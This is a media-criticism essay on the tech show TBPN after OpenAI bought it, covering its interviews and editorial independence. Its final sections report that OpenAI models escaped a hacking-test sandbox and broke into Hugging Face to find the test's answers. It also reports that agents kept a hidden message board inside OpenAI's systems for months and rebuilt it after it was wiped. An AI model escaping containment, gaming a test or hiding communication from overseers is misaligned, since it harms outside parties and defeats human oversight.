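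Embiricos said OpenAI didn't try to maximize running time, which he considered a lagging indicator, since smarter models can take on longer tasks. Hays raised the risk of coming back after sixty hours to find that the agent had gone wrong early on. Embiricos compared using an agent to managing a new employee, who starts with small tasks and gets a sixty-hour one only once the manager trusts them to know when to ask questions. He also thought people would trust agents only when the agents could see more of a team's work, including user feedback and outages.

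Nobody asked what the task was or whether the result worked. Without those details, the claim shows little more than that the agent can run for a long time. An agent can spend sixty hours on something a good programmer would finish in an afternoon. The research organization METR uses a more informative measure: how long a task takes a skilled person, and whether an AI can complete it. By that kind of measure, agents have since completed tasks that take a person a day or more, so Embiricos was right about the direction.

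### Altman in February 2026

TBPN's *Sam Altman Responds to Anthropic's Attack Ads* (2026), an interview from February 5, covered much more than the ads. OpenAI had just launched GPT-5.3-Codex, which Altman called the best coding model in the world, and Frontier, a platform companies use to run agents.

Users could correct the new model mid-task. Altman said this mattered because models couldn't yet learn a job from feedback as a new colleague does, though he expected them to soon. He thought people would increasingly feel that they were managing a team of agents. He also said there was a "capability overhang", a phrase Embiricos had used in October, meaning that models could already do far more than people were using them for. For a while, Altman said, better tools would matter more than extra intelligence. This view suits a company that sells the tools, but one person directing many agents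 was a good description of where software work was going.

Coogan asked whether METR's chart would still make sense once swarms of agents were dividing up the work. Altman doubted that any chart in AI lasts more than a few years. Agents were already getting around their limited memory by handing parts of a job to other agents, much as people do. Some people at OpenAI joked that soon the only chart that mattered would be the one showing AI's effect on GDP. But he pointed out that measured GDP could fall while life gets better, if AI makes enough things cheap.

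He described the same logarithmic relationship between resources and ability as Nadella did, but drew more confidence from it. He said it had held very smoothly for six or eight years and that nobody who predicted a slowdown had been right. Progress since then supports his view.

Near the end, Coogan asked whether a model's IQ had an upper limit. Altman didn't know. He imagined AI inventing new science and running companies, and thought this would feel "very weird" but less strange than it sounds. The natural follow-up was to ask who would control an AI that runs companies, but Hays asked about data centers in space. Altman said they wouldn't provide a meaningful amount of OpenAI's compute within five years.

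The interview barely touched on risk, and it was mostly Altman who raised it. He said companies most often asked about data security, and whether agents might read information and share it where they shouldn't. When Hays mentioned the thousands of messages in the show's chat about GPT-4o, an older model that some users had grown attached to, Altman agreed that relationships with chatbots were something to worry about more. Neither host followed up on either point. They also didn't ask about safety testing, although GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had classed as "High" capability for cybersecurity under its safety framework.

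Ivan Burazin came closer to the subject later in the broadcast, when he argued that agents need isolated computing environments to run code and browse the web. This was a claim about keeping agents contained, though he had an obvious commercial interest in making it because his startup, Daytona, sells such environments.

The ads got more attention. Anthropic was about to run Super Bowl commercials in which chatbots slip advertising into their advice, and OpenAI was preparing to test ads in ChatGPT. When Coogan asked what was wrong with that portrayal, Altman said OpenAI would never put ads into the model's answers, because users would rightly leave. Hays told Altman the commercials were "a little dirty". According to Fortune (2026), TBPN had joined the dispute with a parody website called Claude With Ads.

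Earlier in the show, Coogan had made the best argument on the other side, that ChatGPT's ads could change gradually as Google's search ads did. Google's ads began in a clearly marked yellow box and became harder to tell from ordinary results over the years. Coogan didn't raise this argument with Altman.

Altman said chips were again the bottleneck on compute, after a period when energy had been. He wanted society to decide to pay for more chip factories, although he allowed that normal capitalism might solve the problem. By July he was also blaming himself. *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had "badly undershot" because he "got psyched out by the financial markets". His regret is nearly the opposite of Nadella's warning about the party ending, and in mid-2026 a shortage of compute was the more immediate problem for OpenAI.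 In February, Altman had been keen to "open the floodgates" and let people put any Disney character into Sora videos, but by July OpenAI had shut Sora down to free its chips for coding.

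## How the interviewing was judged, before and after OpenAI bought the show

In February 2026, the month of Altman's second interview, The New Yorker called TBPN's interviews extensive but "inherently friendly". Its example was a question about the kettlebell routine of Alex Karp, who runs the data and defense software company Palantir. A question like that is harmless by itself, but it takes up time with a guest whose company's software is used by armies and police forces. OpenAI bought the show less than two months later. Critics had already complained that Coogan and Hays didn't ask hard questions, and now they also had to consider whether the hosts would still be free to ask them.

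### A verdict the hosts accepted

The Information's Abram Brown had come to a similar view in May 2025, writing that the show kept "just enough independence" from its subjects but felt "none of the pressure for critical coverage" that most journalists would feel. Brown then called in to the show to discuss his article. According to TBPN Digest's *The Information profiles TBPN* (2025), an automated summary, the hosts treated the line as accurate.

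The summary also describes how easy the hosts made it for executives to appear. The show received about 20 pitches a day from public relations firms and turned down 95% of them, preferring people who were active in technology discussions on X. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said they just sent him a video link and he joined. There was no interview beforehand. Coogan and Hays wore suits partly so that the show would look as safe as Bloomberg or CNBC to a nervous publicist. They were trying to put guests at ease, though a guest who hasn't prepared can also be easier to catch out.

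The hosts call their work "enthusiast media" and leave politics out. In 2025 they said they asked what investors wanted to know, such as how much a company would spend and when it would finish building, rather than trying to catch guests out on personal or political matters. That is a reasonable standard for a business show. Nadella's interview meets it fairly well, because Hays asked him about return on investment. Zuckerberg's does badly, because nobody asked what Meta's AI plans would cost. Karp's included talk of his kettlebells, which investors didn't need to know about.

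Others have defended the show on different grounds. Emily Sundberg, author of the business newsletter Feed Me, sees the hosts as entertainers as much as journalists. The CNBC presenter Jim Cramer said they were "not owned", which stopped being true when OpenAI bought the show. Hays does not cheer for everything founders say, and has objected to those who boast about displacing labor.

In an NPR report, Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026), Elizabeth Spiers, a co-founder of the gossip site Gawker, explained the friendliness of the interviews. She said the hosts generally believe that most of what happens in Silicon Valley is good for society, and that this comes across in their coverage. If she is right, they didn't need an owner or a sponsor to tell them to be kind. This also makes the effect of the sale hard to measure, because a soft interview with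 an OpenAI executive after April 2026 could be the result of OpenAI's ownership or just how TBPN has always done interviews.

### What OpenAI paid for

Neither company disclosed the price. Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) put the reported offer in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, and in June Television Academy gave a reported range of $100 million to $125 million. Even $100 million is about 20 times the advertising revenue the show had expected for 2025, and OpenAI reportedly planned to close the advertising business. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion, so it didn't need income from TBPN.

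OpenAI had reasons to want help with its image. Simo led the deal after a run of public relations stumbles, according to The Information's *Why OpenAI’s Fidji Simo Bought the TBPN Podcast*. In March, an NBC News poll found that most American voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The timing still looked odd, because OpenAI's executives had told staff a few weeks earlier to cut back on "side quests", and the company had shut down Sora.

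Ryan Broderick, who writes the internet culture newsletter Garbage Day, joked about the show's small audience in a headline relayed by Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Bought a Livestream No One Watches*. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology at the University of Washington, thought OpenAI wanted the show for that small audience. She told NPR that the company was trying to control the conversation among technology insiders, and that it had bought a niche publication partly because it liked it and could. Her explanation fits the price better than Broderick's joke. A company trying to reach voters would be unlikely to start with an audience of founders and investors.

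A commentary in Fortune (2026) defended the deal by arguing that audiences don't care who funds a show as long as the people they trust keep producing something worth their time. It also said that with such a small audience, a company like OpenAI would usually get its money's worth through branded content and advertising, which would make editorial independence hard to sustain.

Simo had promised in the announcement that TBPN would keep running its own programming, choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Semafor that the agreement included this commitment. Because the terms are private, outsiders can't tell what would happen if OpenAI broke the commitment.

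### Advising the company they cover

In the same memo, Simo gave Coogan and Hays a second job. She wrote that their ideas about communications and marketing had really impressed her and that she wanted to use their talent "outside of the show". She placed TBPN in OpenAI's strategy organization, reporting to Lehane, who runs the company's political work.

Critics considered this worse than the change of owner. The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* argued that "the promises contradict each other" because OpenAI pays the salaries, sets the structure and can replace the staff at any time. Brown, writing in The Information the week of the sale, imagined the hosts coaching Altman before his next late-night television appearance. If they did and Altman then came on TBPN, they would be questioning him about answers they had helped to write.

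A promise of editorial independence doesn't solve this problem. It stops OpenAI from giving orders about the show, but the hosts would still have a professional stake in the message they had worked on. They might also learn about launches or internal troubles that they couldn't mention on air.

Brown reported a more cutting complaint from other journalists, that Coogan and Hays are seldom critical enough to need editorial independence. Brown said he liked the pair, but he recalled asking Hays, less than a year before they sold the whole company, whether they would ever take outside investment. Hays said they could raise about $15 million within an hour, but that it "would destroy us".

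In an X post quoted by Axios, Altman told critics, "I don't expect them to go any easier on us," and joked that he would probably help with "occasional stupid decisions". As the show's owner, he was predicting how his own employees would behave.

Lehane made a more substantial argument, telling Semafor that the show would be more effective the more independent it was and the more people recognized it as independent. So OpenAI has a selfish reason to leave the hosts alone. O'Mara similarly warned that people may take a show less seriously if they see it as a public relations vehicle. The incentive is real, but it is weakest when independence matters most. A tough interview about a product delay would make TBPN look credible and do OpenAI little harm, but one during a lawsuit or a safety failure could cost the company far more than it paid for the show.

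Coogan and Hays responded on TBPN's broadcast that day, April 2. "We can say whatever we want because we're live," Coogan said, and he joked about having to stop and get approval for each sentence. He is right that nobody can edit a live show in advance, but an owner can still influence it by affecting which guests want to come, what the hosts know and what they would rather not bring up. Coogan added that they had never been in the business of scoops, which lowers the stakes a little, since viewers had other places to get their news.

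Coogan told viewers about his history with Altman. In 2013, when Coogan was a first-time founder and a financing round was stuck, he emailed Altman, who had invested in the company. Altman called and sorted it out in about five minutes. Coogan said this left him with the impression that Altman was "founder friendly". He was right to disclose this history, which also helps explain why he might give Altman the benefit of the doubt.

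TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media* reported that Hays said pretty much everything would stay exactly the same, and that he wrote on X that the world was changing quickly "but TBPN will stay the same". But his formal statement in OpenAI's announcement describes the deal as "moving from commentary to real impact" in how AI is distributed and understood. He may have been thinking only of the second job, but saying that he is moving on from commentary gives his critics some support.

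Companies have long owned or sponsored media. NPR's report mentions *General Electric Theater*, which Ronald Reagan presented in the 1950s. Reagan also toured General Electric's plants to speak for the company, so he too had two jobs. But he introduced dramas, and nobody relied on him for news about General Electric or its competitors.

TBPN's staff soon appeared in OpenAI's own programming. On May 19, a livestream went behind the scenes at the show, and OpenAI Academy's *On the Air with AI* lists Tyler Cosgrove, a TBPN co-host who builds its internal software, among the speakers. A talk about how a studio works is harmless, and the listing discloses that OpenAI had acquired the show. Coogan's on-air message for Codex in September was closer to what the critics had feared.

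### Who still comes on

Axios doubted that TBPN could still get interviews with OpenAI's competitors, and thought the show might come to resemble ordinary company content, full of OpenAI's partners and investors. SiliconANGLE (2026) shared this doubt about guests and also questioned whether rivals would keep advertising. Google was then sponsoring the show to promote Gemini.

By August, the sponsor list no longer included Gemini or Cognition, whose coding agent competes with Codex. This is weak evidence that rivals withdrew, because most of the other sponsors were gone too.

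The guest list is harder to interpret. On the day of the sale, Coogan said Altman had been the first head of an AI lab to come on the show, and that he hoped to have others. The guests named in TBPN's episode titles from July 13 to August 15, 2026 don't include Altman or the head of any other frontier lab. The best-known AI executive among them is Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, who appeared on July 23. AMD has a large deal to supply OpenAI with chips, so her visit fits Axios's prediction, but any business show would have wanted her as a guest.

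Five weeks in summer are too short to settle the matter, because even before the sale the heads of AI companies came on only a few times a year. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic stopped sending people. Its researcher Sholto Douglas appeared on the same day as Altman in February, during the dispute over the Super Bowl ads. The show's old boast of being the "Switzerland of technology" depended on hosting rivals in this way.

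The choice of subjects is more reassuring. When Apple sued OpenAI in July, the show led with the story and spent almost 25 minutes on it. An owner trying to keep bad news off the air would have suppressed that story first.

### The Hugging Face break-in

A week later the show had a much harder story to cover. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. On July 21, OpenAI confirmed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test of their hacking ability.

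TBPN led with the story the next day and gave it about 16 minutes. In TBPN's *AI Agents Hack Hugging Face, White House Promotes Science’s Golden Age* (2026), the half-hour cut of that broadcast, Coogan explained the main facts clearly. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model with some of their normal cybersecurity restrictions turned off. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. He also passed on an embarrassing detail from the economist Alex Tabarrok, that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to help with its defense because leading American models refused requests that looked like hacking.

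Coogan and Cosgrove then argued about whether the models had gone wrong. Cosgrove thought people were picturing a model that got stuck on a math problem and decided to hack someone. He said this was a hacking test, and the prompt had told the model to look for exploits. Coogan replied that students may use a calculator in an exam but may not store the answers in it, and that a cage fighter can punch the opponent but not the referee. He thought the models had violated the spirit of the test, and that the prompt should at least have told them not to leave the sandbox, the closed environment where the test was supposed to run. Neither had seen the full prompt, and Cosgrove said its contents would matter a lot.

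It was a real disagreement, and Coogan took the side less comfortable for OpenAI. He also rejected the investor Bill Gurley's joke that the incident was like telling a computer to hack something and being amazed when it did. Coogan pointed out that nobody had told the models to hack Hugging Face. He read out advice from Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, that labs should have their models look for holes in their own systems before any further testing. Hays was more interested in what the models could do. He said that if you told a five-year-old to hack the Federal Reserve and the child managed it, you would at least be impressed.

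The discussion, though, was almost entirely about the models rather than the company. Nobody in the cut asked when OpenAI had found out, why five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's, or who had been watching the test. Others in the industry were asking for more information, and Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. In the article, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said little more than that the company was still investigating and took the matter seriously. Coogan and Hays were unusually well placed to ask him for more, since they work for the same company and had interviewed him for half an hour on the day GPT-5 launched.

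They also didn't mention in the cut that OpenAI owns TBPN. Regular viewers knew, but the show reaches many people through clips and shortened episodes. Someone who came across this one would have heard three OpenAI employees discuss whether OpenAI's models had misbehaved, without being told who employed them. Newspapers usually disclose the relationship when they write about their owners. Doing the same on TBPN would take about five seconds and would be the easiest of the critics' requests to meet.

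The cut opened and closed with "Regulate Me", a comic song made with the AI music generator Suno. In it, the head of an AI lab begs Washington to step in because what he has built is too powerful for him. It is a decent joke about lab leaders who call for regulation while racing ahead, but it was a strange choice for that day, because OpenAI, which owns the show, had just lost control of its models.

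TBPN returned to the story on August 6, after an OpenAI employee, Michael Dalton, had described the incident at the Black Hat security conference. Coogan opened the episode with a mock-solemn apology for having said that nobody can surf on a lake. He then spent about eight minutes on Dalton's account, much of it reading from news reports. OpenAI's agents had built a hidden message board inside the company's software systems and used it for months to help each other with their tests. They divided up work, deleted each other's files by accident and began to suspect an impostor among them. Coogan was about as blunt as an outside reporter would have been, saying that all this had gone "completely unnoticed by the humans running OpenAI".

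These details also weaken Cosgrove's argument from July. A prompt that encourages hacking might explain why an agent attacked the wrong target, but it doesn't explain nearly as well why many agents kept up a secret channel for months and rebuilt it after OpenAI wiped it. Coogan didn't return to the earlier debate. He joked that the agents just wanted to chat and needed a water cooler, reported that OpenAI was slowing its research to improve security, and wished good luck to everyone working on the problem. Again, nobody in the segment mentioned the show's owner. The notes published with the episode name its ten sponsors but not OpenAI.

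Coogan read out that the agents' tampering caused an outage on July 4, which led OpenAI to discover the message board. OpenAI wiped the system, but within days the agents were communicating again. Hugging Face was attacked in the middle of July. So OpenAI seems to have known that its agents were secretly working together a week or more before they broke into another company, and it went on testing them. That deserved a question, and an interviewer with Brockman's phone number could have asked him why the testing continued.
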